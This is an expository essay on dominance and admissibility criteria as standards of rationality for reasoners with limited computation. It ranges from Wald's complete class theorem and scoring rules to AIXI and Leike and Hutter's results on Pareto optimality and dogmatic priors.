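# Non-dominance criteria as standards of rationality for resource-bounded reasoners

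## What it means for a reasoner to be undominated

Under a non-dominance criterion, a reasoner is rational when no rival from a stated class does better by a stated measure. Statisticians use such criteria to judge estimation methods, computer scientists use them to judge learning algorithms, and philosophers use them to defend the laws of probability. The criteria matter most for resource-bounded reasoners, whose limited time or memory prevents them from working out all the consequences of what they know. These reasoners cannot meet the more familiar standard, which is to choose whatever has the highest expected value given all one knows and everything that follows from it.

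*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. In Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, a person assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and takes the option with the highest expected payoff. But the digit is fixed by the definition of pi, not by chance, and a reasoner who had drawn every consequence of that definition would know it. So the theory's only advice is to compute the digit, bet on it if it is 1, and otherwise take the 0.6.

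Nobody can follow that advice. As far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, it is an open question whether anyone could guess the nth digit better than at random in fewer than about n steps, and 10¹⁰⁰ steps is far more than any real computer could take. Taking the 0.6 still looks rational. If no feasible calculation predicts such digits better than a coin toss, the digit is worth 0.5 to someone who cannot compute it, which is less than 0.6. If the digit turns out to be 1, the person who took the sure payment has given up 0.4, but they don't seem to have reasoned badly.

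### Logical omniscience

The useless advice assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical and mathematical truth. Jaakko Hintikka identified the problem in 1962, in the logic of knowledge. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) formulates the assumption more generally, so that an agent who knows a statement knows all its consequences. Alan Turing had already complained about this way of thinking, in a remark that opens Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Turing grants that it is often useful to assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with it, but adds that people too easily forget that the assumption is false.

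In probability theory, the assumption follows from the law that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. It can still be uncertain about an unseen coin toss, because no amount of thinking reveals how the coin fell, but it cannot be uncertain about what a known program will print, as people routinely are.

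Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker consistency requirement for limited reasoners. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation of Bayesian decision theory, raised the problem against his own theory in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). To comply fully with the theory, he noted, someone who must bet money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether one could amend the theory to allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". The journal misprinted this passage, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the wording of Savage's draft.

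In the same year, Ian Hacking discussed Savage's passage at the start of *Slightly more realistic personal probability*. He relaxed the law so that B must be at least as probable as A only once the person has proved that A implies B. This allows a probability of 0.5 on the digit, but on its own it equally allows 0.99. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it doesn't specify which probabilities to hold before finding a proof.

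Good's later answer, from 1983, was to imagine an accomplice who knows the digit and reveals only part of what they know, so that one can be coherently uncertain about the accomplice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this as a trick that changes the subject, which seems right because the bettor wanted to know about pi.

Bruno de Finetti, the other main founder of the subjective theory, accepted this sort of uncertainty. In his 1974 preface, reproduced in the blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he wrote that one may be uncertain about things that calculation would settle but that one is unwilling or unable to calculate. But his best-known argument for the laws of probability, that a person who violates them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, rules out such uncertainty. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a bookmaker can construct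 such a set by knowing just one logical fact that the other party does not, so anyone who is not logically omniscient can be made to lose this way.

Limited computing time is only part of what keeps people from being omniscient. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a chess player who learns from a friend that a certain reply would be checkmate. The player already knew how every piece could move but had not put the facts together. Schwarz thinks the central problem is how agents store and retrieve information, which much of the literature leaves out. The criteria below mostly leave it out too, and represent a reasoner's limits by a cap on running time.

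### Dominance in a small table

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every case considered and better in at least one. Suppes, in *The Measurement of Belief*, describes a bread distributor who must decide how many loaves to buy before knowing the weather. The "bad plan" is an invented addition to Suppes's payoffs for 700, 800 and 900 loaves.

| | 700 loaves | 800 loaves | 900 loaves | Bad plan |
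|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 | $18.00 |
| No rain | $21.00 | $24.00 | $26.50 | $23.00 |

Buying 800 loaves dominates the bad plan because it brings in a dollar more in either weather, so the distributor can reject the bad plan without any opinion about whether it will rain. Suppes's own three options are all undominated, because each does better than each of the others in one kind of weather and worse in the other. Buying 800 loaves is undominated even though it is not the best choice in either weather.

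The distributor needs a prior, an assignment of probabilities to the cases before any evidence comes in, to choose the best of the undominated options. Let q be the probability of rain. The expected payoffs are 21 dollars for 700 loaves, 24 − 5q for 800 and 26.5 − 9.5q for 900. Ordering 900 loaves is best when q is below 5/9 (about 0.556), 800 is best between 5/9 and 0.6, and 700 is best above 0.6. No value of q makes the bad plan best. In this table, the undominated options are exactly those that some prior makes best. Wald's complete class theorem, a central result of statistical decision theory, shows that a similar correspondence holds for a much wider range of problems.

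The example also shows that non-dominance is a weak requirement. A distributor who is nearly certain of sunshine and buys 700 loaves has made a poor choice given their own beliefs, but has not chosen a dominated option. Reasoners who disagree sharply with one another can also all be undominated.

### Four choices in every criterion

A dominance standard for reasoners must specify which rivals to consider, which cases to compare them on, how to measure performance, and whether the comparison must hold at a fixed time or only in the limit. Each choice can change the verdict on the pi bet.

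Whether a reasoner is undominated depends on which rival methods it is compared with. One conceivable method, computing the digit and then picking the better option, earns 0.6 if the digit is 0 and 1 if it is 1, so it dominates both the sure 0.6 and betting on the digit. If that method counts as a rival, every real reasoner is dominated. If all methods that need 10¹⁰⁰ steps are excluded, the two simple choices remain, and neither dominates the other. Adding rivals can matter just as much. If the bread distributor has a plan worth $18.00 in rain and $24.50 otherwise, none of Suppes's three options dominates it, but tossing a fair coin between 800 and 900 loaves does, because it averages $18.00 in rain and $25.25 otherwise.

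The choice of cases can reintroduce the assumption of logical omniscience. The comparison above had two rows, one for each value of the digit, but only one of those values is logically possible. If we remove the impossible row, one of the simple choices dominates the other. Limiting computing time doesn't prevent this, because the winning program names the right option without calculating anything. To avoid this, a criterion for bounded reasoners has to keep some cases that an omniscient reasoner would rule out. One proposal listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry keeps both rows by counting an event as "apparently possible" until the agent has determined that it conflicts with the agent's information. Another approach replaces the single bet with an endless sequence of bets, so that a program with a few correct answers built in eventually runs out of them.

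The measure of performance can be money, accuracy or something else, and it may or may not include the cost of thinking. If computing the digit costs an amount c, the computing method earns 0.6 − c or 1 − c. It no longer dominates the sure payment for any positive c, and is dominated by it once c exceeds 0.4. Savage asked for this allowance for the cost of thinking, which is easy to make in a one-off bet with a known cost. It is harder to make when a reasoner does not know what a line of thought will cost or yield before pursuing it, which is usually the case.

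Oesterheld and colleagues hold that there can be no theory, for problems in general, of how best to spend ten hours on a particular computer or what odds to offer a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. They ask instead that a reasoner who faces a series of decisions learn to do well in the limit. If remote digits of pi are unpredictable in the relevant sense, the reasoner must converge to even odds on them but need not start there. This is a large concession, because a reasoner who bets absurdly for a trillion rounds and sensibly ever after satisfies any requirement that concerns only the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar point about consistency in the limit, which permits a reasoner to have full confidence in each of two contradictory claims about a program's output until the reasoner can run the program.

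### Losses, scores and running time

Statisticians usually work with loss, a number that is larger for worse outcomes. The bread distributor's loss can be the payoff with its sign reversed. The right loss is less obvious for someone who states probabilities, and a careless choice can reward exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain has probability 0.7, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 1 has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the forecaster does better by claiming to be certain of rain.

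Squaring the distance solves this problem. A forecaster whose actual probability is 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for reporting 0.7, against 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.3 for reporting 1. In general, a forecaster whose actual probability is q and who reports p expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A scoring rule is called proper if reporting one's actual probability gives the best expected score. Squared error also gives sensible results on digits of pi. Someone who reports 0.5 for every remote binary digit is penalized 0.25 each time. Someone who always reports a 0.9 chance of a 1 is penalized 0.01 when the digit is 1 and 0.81 when it is 0, an average of 0.41 if half the digits are 1s.

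Running time is the number of elementary steps a method takes, as a function of the problem's size n. A method runs in O(f(n)) time if, for large enough n, it takes at most some fixed multiple of f(n) steps. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers, for example, takes O(n²) steps. A method runs in polynomial time if it runs in O(nᵏ) time for some constant k. Computer scientists generally consider polynomial-time methods efficient and exponential-time methods, which may take 2ⁿ steps, inefficient. Aaronson gives the example of searching for a proof 1,000 symbols long by trying every string of 1,000 bits. The stars would burn out long before a computer had checked all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings.

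Treating polynomial-time methods as efficient and exponential-time methods as inefficient is a convention, and it has obvious oddities. Aaronson notes that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Researchers keep the convention because it has matched practical experience well, it hardly depends on the design of the machine, and an efficient method that calls another efficient method is still efficient.

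The size of a problem is the length of the question. The number 10¹⁰⁰ has only 101 decimal digits, and multiplying two numbers of that length takes roughly ten thousand steps. A method that reaches the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi in steps proportional to 10¹⁰⁰ is therefore exponential in the length of the question. This is why a bet that fits in one sentence can take more steps to settle than any computer could carry out.

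### Wald, betting and regret

The criteria fall into three families, and only the first uses dominance in the strict sense of the bread table. This is admissibility, the statistician Abraham Wald's criterion, which a method passes if no available method has an expected loss at least as low in every state of the world and lower in at least one. In the betting family, the reasoner's probabilities serve as prices, and the reasoner passes if no bettor from a given class can make money from those prices in a specified way, such as winning without limit while risking only a bounded amount. In the regret family, the reasoner makes a long series of decisions alongside a set of experts. It passes if its average shortfall per round, relative to the expert who did best in hindsight, shrinks to zero.

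## Wald's admissibility and the complete class theorem

Abraham Wald applied dominance to decision rules, which assign an action to each observation the reasoner might make. The risk of a rule δ in a state of the world θ, written R(θ, δ), is the rule's average loss over the observations that θ might produce. A rule therefore has a separate risk in each state, and calculating these risks doesn't require a prior over the states.

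Suppose the bread distributor hears a weather forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not it rains. One rule is to buy 700 loaves after a forecast of rain and 900 otherwise. In rain, this rule earns 0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 17 = $20.20 on average, and in dry weather it earns 0.8 × 26.5 + 0.2 × 21 = $25.40. Always buying 800 loaves, which no rule dominated without a forecast, earns $19.00 and $24.00, so the rule that uses the forecast dominates it.

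A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it in risk. A set of rules is a complete class if every rule outside it is dominated by a rule inside it. The set of all rules is trivially complete, so the question is how small a complete class can be. A Bayes rule for a prior π minimises the average risk Σ π(θ)R(θ, δ), where R(θ, δ) is the risk of rule δ in state θ. Wald's complete class theorem states that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the Bayes rules form a complete class, so every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.

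### From an admissible rule to a prior

Abram Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) gives an example with two possible worlds and three options. The first option yields 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, written (1, 10). The other two yield (2, 2) and (10, 1). None of the three dominates another. But an agent who tosses a fair coin to choose between the first and third options gets 5.5 on average in either world, which beats 2 in both. Any coin that selects the first option with a probability between 1/9 and 8/9 also beats 2 on average in both worlds. The option (2, 2) is therefore inadmissible once the agent may randomise.

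There is also no prior under which it maximises expected payoff. If the first world has probability q, the first option has an expected payoff of 10 − 9q and the third has 1 + 9q. At least one of these is always 5.5 or more. The theorem generalises this correspondence between being undominated and maximising expected payoff under some prior. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) give the full proof in *Bayes with No Shame*, using only a little geometry.

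Suppose there are k states. A rule has one risk per state, and these k risks are the coordinates of a point r. The points for all available rules make up the risk set. If an agent uses the rule at r with probability λ and the rule at r′ with probability 1 − λ, its risks are λr + (1 − λ)r′, a point on the line segment between r and r′. So the risk set contains the segment between any two of its points, which means it is convex.

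We take an admissible rule with risks r\* and enlarge the risk set by adding every point that is at least as bad in every coordinate as some achievable point. The enlarged set is still convex, and r\* lies on its boundary. Otherwise, we could lower every coordinate of r\* slightly and remain inside the set. Some rule would then have lower risk in every state, which contradicts admissibility.

Every boundary point of a convex set lies on a flat surface that has the whole set on one side of it. The surface is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general. Algebraically, there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, not all zero, such that every point r in the enlarged set satisfies w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ ≥ w₁r\*₁ + … + wₖr\*ₖ. The weights form the surface's normal vector, which is perpendicular to the surface.

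None of the weights can be negative, because adding 1 to the jth coordinate of r\* gives another point in the enlarged set, and the inequality for that point reduces to wⱼ ≥ 0. Dividing the weights by their sum gives non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which is a prior. The inequality then means that no rule has a lower average risk under this prior than the admissible one, so the admissible rule is a Bayes rule.

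In Demski's example, the mixtures of the first and third options lie on the line where the two payoffs add up to 11. The normal to that line weights both worlds equally, so the matching prior gives each world a probability of 1/2.

### Priors that rule something out

The converse holds if the prior gives every state a positive probability. Suppose a rule minimises average risk under such a prior. A rival that dominated it would have lower risk in some state and higher risk in none, so its average risk would be lower, which is impossible. The argument fails if the prior gives some state a probability of zero. For example, if an option paying (10, 0) is added to Demski's three, someone certain of the first world is indifferent between (10, 0) and (10, 1), although (10, 1) dominates.

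Demski originally claimed that every admissible rule is optimal under some prior that is positive everywhere. Jessica Taylor refuted this in a comment on the post. In one counterexample, a forecaster gives a probability p that a coin will land heads, and the loss is the squared error, which is p² for tails and (1 − p)² for heads. Always forecasting 0 is admissible, because any other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But a forecaster who thinks heads has a positive probability q minimises expected loss by reporting q, and so never reports 0. Forecasting 0 is optimal only under a prior that gives tails probability 1.

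Demski replied that he had assumed a strict inequality where the hyperplane theorem gives only a weak one. He suspected that his claim might still hold when there are finitely many actions but did not know how to prove it. A classical theorem confirms it for finitely many states and basic rules, as Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) point out in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*. The coin example shows why finiteness matters. Under a prior that gives heads probability q, moving from a forecast of 0 to a forecast of p changes the expected loss by p(p − 2q). If the forecaster can report any number and q is positive, any forecast between 0 and 2q has a lower expected loss than 0 does. If only multiples of 0.1 are allowed, 0 is the best report for anyone who gives heads a probability of less than 0.05.

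Duanmu and colleagues extend the result to infinite problems by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If q is infinitesimal, p(p − 2q) is positive for every ordinary positive p, so forecasting 0 is again best. They prove that whenever agents may mix rules, every admissible rule is optimal in this sense under a prior that gives each state at least an infinitesimal probability. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (2020), Che, Kim and colleagues reach a similar result in welfare economics using ordinary numbers. They maximise in stages, with weights that may be zero at first but are eventually all positive. For the coin, the first stage would minimise the loss from tails alone, and the second would break any ties by minimising the loss from heads.

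These repairs make the theorem tidier, but they also show that admissibility is a weak standard for forecasters, since someone who always forecasts 0 for an ordinary coin meets it.

### Whether the prior explains the choice

The proof starts with a rule and works backwards to a prior that the agent may never have held or calculated with. Taylor raised this objection to Demski's use of the theorem in social choice, where each state becomes a person and each risk becomes that person's loss. By the same geometry, any Pareto-optimal outcome (one that can't be improved for anyone without harming someone else) maximises a weighted sum of the people's utilities.

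Taylor's counterexample was Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. That outcome also maximises some weighted sum, but the parties didn't start with those weights, which are inferred from the outcome afterwards. In Taylor's terms, the weighted sum rationalises the outcome but does not generate it. She added that the point also works as a criticism of Bayesianism.

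Demski's example supports this. An agent with no opinion about which world is actual might want the best guaranteed expected payoff. It would then choose the fair coin toss, which gives 5.5 in both worlds. The matching prior is even, but under that prior the first option, the third option and every mixture of the two are equally good. So the prior is consistent with choosing the coin toss but doesn't explain why the agent preferred it.

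Demski basically agreed, and asked what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy would lead to. This concedes a lot if the theorem is supposed to show that rational agents have probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. The theorem shows only that an undominated agent chooses as though it had some prior. This partly helps resource-bounded reasoners, since a program can be admissible without storing a prior or computing an average over states. But knowing that a program is admissible isn't enough to conclude that its choices make sense given its beliefs.

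### Plausible methods that fail

Berestycki and Sejdinovic (2019), in lecture slides for an Oxford statistics course, call admissibility a weak requirement because it only requires a method to lack a fault, not to have a merit. It still excludes some methods that look sensible. In one of their examples, a number X is uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown limit θ, and the statistician estimates θ by multiplying X by a constant a. Under squared error, the risk is (a²/3 − a + 1)θ².

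Setting a = 1 gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed number most probable. Setting a = 2 gives an estimate that is right on average. Both have a risk of θ²/3. Setting a = 1.5 gives an estimate with neither property, but its risk is θ²/4, which is lower whatever θ is, so it dominates both. The calculation does not prove that 1.5X is admissible, because a rule outside this family might dominate it.

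Polson and Zantedeschi discuss a more familiar method. After n independent trials with the same unknown chance of success θ, a forecaster gives the probability of success on the next trial as the observed frequency S/n, where S is the number of successes. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, and it approaches θ as the trials accumulate. It also passes a natural test of self-consistency, because if we take the current forecast at face value, the next forecast will equal it on average. For example, after two successes in three trials the forecast is 2/3. If that is the chance of success, the next forecast will be 3/4 with probability 2/3 and 2/4 with probability 1/3, which averages 2/3.

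The trouble appears under log loss, a proper scoring rule in which the penalty is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. An event that the forecaster called impossible then carries an infinite penalty. The alternative is to forecast (S + ½)/(n + 1), which is the Bayes rule for a particular prior on θ. With three trials, the two methods give these forecasts:

| Successes in three trials | S/3 | (S + ½)/4 |
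|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |

Suppose θ is 0.9. The chance of three successes followed by a failure is 0.729 × 0.1 = 0.0729, and the chance of three failures followed by a success is 0.0009. So the frequency forecaster incurs an infinite loss about 7 percent of the time, and its expected loss is infinite. The other forecaster's expected loss is about 0.39, or about 0.82 if θ is 0.5. For every θ strictly between 0 and 1 and every number of trials, the frequency forecaster's expected loss is infinite and the other forecaster's is finite, so the other forecaster dominates.

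Whether the alternative dominates the frequency forecast depends on both the loss and the list of cases. If θ may also be exactly 0, the frequency forecaster has zero loss there, while the alternative loses −ln 0.875 ≈ 0.13. Any rule that matched the frequency forecaster's loss at θ = 0 would have to forecast 0 after three failures, so it would also have infinite expected loss for every θ strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the cases θ = 0 and θ = 1 therefore makes the frequency forecast admissible. The alternative also doesn't dominate under squared error. With three trials and θ = 0.5, the mean squared distance between forecast and θ is 0.083 for the observed frequency and 0.047 for the alternative. At θ = 0.01, the figures are 0.003 and 0.017.

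The most famous estimator that admissibility excludes is the obvious one for several quantities at once. Suppose a statistician measures three or more quantities, each with an independent, normally distributed error of variance 1, and wants a low total squared error. The obvious estimate is the measurements themselves. The James–Stein estimator has a lower risk whatever the true values are. It moves all the measurements towards a fixed point, by an amount that depends on how far they are from it. With ten quantities, the obvious estimate has a risk of 10 everywhere, while the James–Stein estimator's risk is 2 when the true values are at the fixed point and approaches 10 as they move away from it.

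The result startled statisticians because the quantities can be entirely unrelated. Rougier (2015), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, suggests that "Stein's bombshell" would be a fair name for it. It also shows a limitation of the complete class theorem. As *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) explains, every admissible rule in a suitably regular infinite problem is a limit of Bayes rules, but Stein's example shows that such a limit can be inadmissible.

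### One world or two

All these examples concern uncertainty about facts that calculation alone could not settle. A resource-bounded reasoner is also uncertain about mathematics, so we need to know how the criterion treats that uncertainty. Suppose a reasoner forecasts the probability p that the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, our earlier example, is a 1, with squared error as the loss.

If only logically possible worlds count as states, there is just one state, and the only admissible forecast is certainty in the truth, because only that forecast has no error. The criterion then requires logical omniscience, as it does for the bet on this digit.

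If both answers count as states, a forecast of p has a risk of p² in one and (1 − p)² in the other, so changing p lowers one risk only by raising the other. Randomising doesn't help, because varying the forecast gives a higher expected squared error in both states than always reporting its average. So every forecast from 0 to 1 is admissible, including 0.999.

Admissibility can still allow poor forecasts over a longer series of questions. Suppose a reasoner must forecast a million remote digits one after another, learning each answer before the next forecast, and every string of a million digits counts as a possible state. Always forecasting 0.9 is the Bayes rule for a prior in which each digit is independently a 1 with probability 0.9. That prior gives every string a positive probability, so by the converse theorem the rule is admissible, even though its forecasts would never change if half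 the digits turned out to be 0. An admissibility criterion can reject this rule only by excluding some strings from the possible states, and someone has to decide which. The problem is worse when the states include every environment that a computer could simulate, since Pareto optimality then excludes very little.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, encounter the same dilemma in an example about prime numbers. An agent receives a number and must choose a program that answers "prime", "not prime" or "pass". A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing earns $1. If the agent chooses the program after seeing the number, the best choice is one that prints the right answer and stops, but the agent doesn't know which program that is.

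One solution is to make the agent choose a program before seeing the number. A program could still contain a table of all the answers, but for numbers of up to 40 binary digits the table would need about a trillion entries, so a limit on program size would exclude it. The other solution is to add states that are mathematically impossible, such as one in which a composite number is prime or a slow program finishes early, and have the agent assign probabilities to them. In the formal version of the example, a right answer earns 10 points, passing earns 1, and missing the deadline deducts 10. An agent who is sure that a program answers correctly should run it unless the chance of missing the deadline is above 90 percent.

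That is sensible advice for someone who already has the probabilities. Halpern and colleagues treat them as part of the agent's description. Admissibility cannot determine them, since any probabilities that are positive in every state lead to an admissible choice.

### When mixing and searching have a cost

The first step of the proof requires that an agent can randomise between two rules without losing any payoff. Suppose that in Demski's example randomising reduces the payoff by 4 units, while choosing an option outright leaves it unchanged. The fair coin toss now yields 1.5 in each world, and no other mixture reaches 2 in both. The option (2, 2) is now admissible, but still no prior makes it best, because under any prior one of the other two pure options has an expected payoff of at least 5.5. The risk set is no longer convex, and the complete class theorem fails.

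Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, show that a penalty for randomising also undermines other standard results. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a player loses 1 unit of payoff for using a fixed move and 2 units for randomising. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move has an expected payoff, before penalties, at least as high as any random strategy. Its penalty is one unit smaller, so neither player would randomise in an equilibrium. But the best reply to a fixed move is the move that beats it, and two players cannot both beat each other, so the game has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that if randomising carries no penalty, an equilibrium is guaranteed under some natural conditions.

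How much this matters depends on what limits the reasoner. Convexity holds if the limit is polynomial running time, because a program that chooses at random between two polynomial-time programs still runs in polynomial time. It can fail under a fixed limit on memory, because a program that mixes two others has to contain both.

Finding a better rule also takes computation. *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) shows that this can be done in polynomial time when the payoff table is already written out and mixing is allowed. The task is to find probabilities on the available options that maximise the total improvement over all columns, subject to the mixture's payoff being at least as high as the given option's in every column. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For (2, 2) in Demski's example, every mixture of the other two options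 has a total payoff of 11 across the two worlds, an improvement of 7.

The search gets harder if the agent may not randomise and sees some private information before acting. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether any other fixed plan dominates a given one is then NP-complete. Comparing two plans is easy, but the number of rivals grows exponentially with the number of things the agent might see. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If the agent may randomise, the problem is again a linear program. So an agent that cannot randomise may lose both the guarantee that a prior supports its choice and an efficient way to check whether the choice is dominated.

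The table can also be too large to write down. An agent who sees the answers to n yes-or-no questions and then chooses between two actions has 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans, which is about 4 billion for five questions and more than 10³⁰⁰ for ten. For some sequential games, *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) avoids listing every plan by working directly on the tree of moves. Its method finds dominated actions in time polynomial in the size of the tree when there are two players who forget nothing and see each other's moves. But the tree can still grow exponentially with the number of moves.

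Statisticians face a version of this difficulty even without a formal limit on computing. Rougier notes that someone can know a rule is inadmissible without knowing which rule dominates it. An arbitrary admissible rule may do worse in some states, so it is not wrong to keep using the inadmissible rule until someone finds one that dominates it. Sometimes nobody knows whether such a rule exists. This is still the case, despite long study, for the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines two samples of different reliability to estimate their common mean. Duanmu and colleagues proved only that no estimator in a restricted class of unbiased estimators dominates it.

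Rougier also states an assumption that most definitions leave out. He writes that nobody who had both rules would use the dominated one if the two take about the same resources to compute. That condition often fails for a bounded reasoner. One could respond by comparing a rule only with rivals that the reasoner could feasibly find and run, but then a reasoner that searches badly would count as rational more easily than one that searches well, because its rule would have fewer rivals.

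### Correcting an agent by helping it

Demski prefers the complete class argument to the betting arguments for probability because in it an adviser demonstrates an agent's irrationality by offering something better, whereas in a betting argument a bookmaker does so by taking the agent's money. For example, an agent about to take (2, 2) can learn of the coin toss worth 5.5 in either world and switch to it without changing any opinion about which world is actual.

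He grants that betting arguments are useful in practice and may persuade people to think in probabilities. But he objects that they define belief as willingness to bet and then criticise a person's actual decisions by describing what would happen in hypothetical games. Someone who never meets the bookmaker, or declines to bet, has lost nothing. Dominance concerns the decision the agent actually faces, and the agent already cares about the loss from choosing a dominated rule. Polson and Zantedeschi call admissible rules "no-shame" rules for a similar reason, since a dominated rule falls short by the standard its own user chose.

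The argument still assumes that the agent has a numerical loss, and the definition of risk already contains probabilities, both for observations and for mixtures. Demski removes the first kind of probability by dividing the states more finely. A single world in which a thermometer sometimes misreads a temperature of zero becomes two worlds, one in which it reads zero and another in which it reads one. Removing the second kind takes more work, and he only sketches it. He would treat each coin toss as a further fact about the world and derive numerical utilities from the agent's preferences within each world.

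For a bounded reasoner, the appeal of the argument depends on how much the adviser is allowed to know. An adviser who points out the coin toss in Demski's example is using something the agent could have checked in seconds. An adviser who has somehow computed the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi can also improve on the agent's forecast, just as a bookmaker who knew the digit could win the agent's money. Whether the agent gains from the advice or loses the bet, its only shortcoming was not knowing a digit that it had no feasible way to work out.

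## Dominance over all environments and within a time limit

An adviser with unlimited computing time can improve on any real reasoner. We can prevent this by judging the reasoner across so many environments that no adviser could do better in all of them, or by admitting only rivals that work within the reasoner's own time limit. Either change can make a dominance criterion useless. Every way of acting, even doing nothing, is undominated if the environments include all those that a computer could simulate. And no predictor can match all the predictors that share its time limit.

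### AIXI and all computable environments

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical model of general intelligence. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It begins with a universal prior, which gives every computable environment a positive probability and favours those that a shorter program can simulate. It updates this prior on what it observes and chooses actions that maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, but that AIXI doesn't earn the highest possible reward in every environment.

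A policy specifies an action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. Its value in an environment is its expected discounted reward there. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. This is Wald's admissibility, with environments as the states and value in place of risk. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal. The proof uses the same argument that shows a Bayes rule is admissible if its prior is positive everywhere. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as necessary but not sufficient for an agent to be optimal.

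Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, so the criterion rules out no policy. Suppose policy B dominates policy A. Then B must do better than A in some environment, so some history that both policies could produce must lead them to act differently. Take the shortest such history, and let k be the step at which they then act differently.

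We can now construct an environment that plays back the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does. From step k on, it gives a reward of 1 at every step if the agent took A's action at step k, and 0 otherwise. The two policies receive the same rewards before step k, and A receives more from then on, so B does not dominate A. For example, if the reward at step t counts for 1/2ᵗ and the policies first differ at step 3, A's advantage is 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4. The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program needs to contain only one finite history and one action.

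Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", and every policy has one against every challenger. Each needs only finitely many internal states, so restricting the list to simple finite environments doesn't solve the problem. The bread distributor's table would have the same defect if we added enough rows. For example, if we added a kind of day on which a benefactor gives $100 to anyone who followed the bad plan, no other plan in the table would dominate the bad one.

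### Weighting the environments

The obvious reply is that buddy environments are contrived and should count for little. Hutter had already proposed a stronger condition along these lines, "balanced" Pareto optimality, which requires a policy to have the highest average value when environments are weighted by the universal prior. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his exposition of AIXI, points out that a large gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few others. AIXI meets this condition by construction. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed the same average as a measure of an agent's intelligence.

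But there are many universal priors, because the length of the shortest program for an environment depends on the programming language, or more formally on the universal Turing machine (a machine that can run any program). Leike and Hutter show how much this choice matters by constructing a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy one likes.

For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves just like the ordinary universal mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Suppose a prior gives this environment about 99 percent of the probability and spreads the remaining 1 percent over all computable environments in their original proportions. Every computable environment still has positive probability, so this is a universal prior.

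An agent with this prior expects at most about 1 percent of the maximum reward if it deviates, so it obeys as long as it expects more than that from obeying. While it obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations, so experience can't correct the belief and the threatening environment keeps its 99 percent share of the probability indefinitely.

AIXI can do very badly with a dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior sticks to that policy and does worse than random guessing. Given a choice of slot machines, it can stay forever with any machine that pays something. The choice of prior can also bring AIXI's score on someone else's intelligence measure arbitrarily close to the minimum, or any computable policy's score arbitrarily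 close to the maximum. Every computable policy has a universal prior that nearly matches it, much as every admissible rule has a prior behind it in the complete class theorem.

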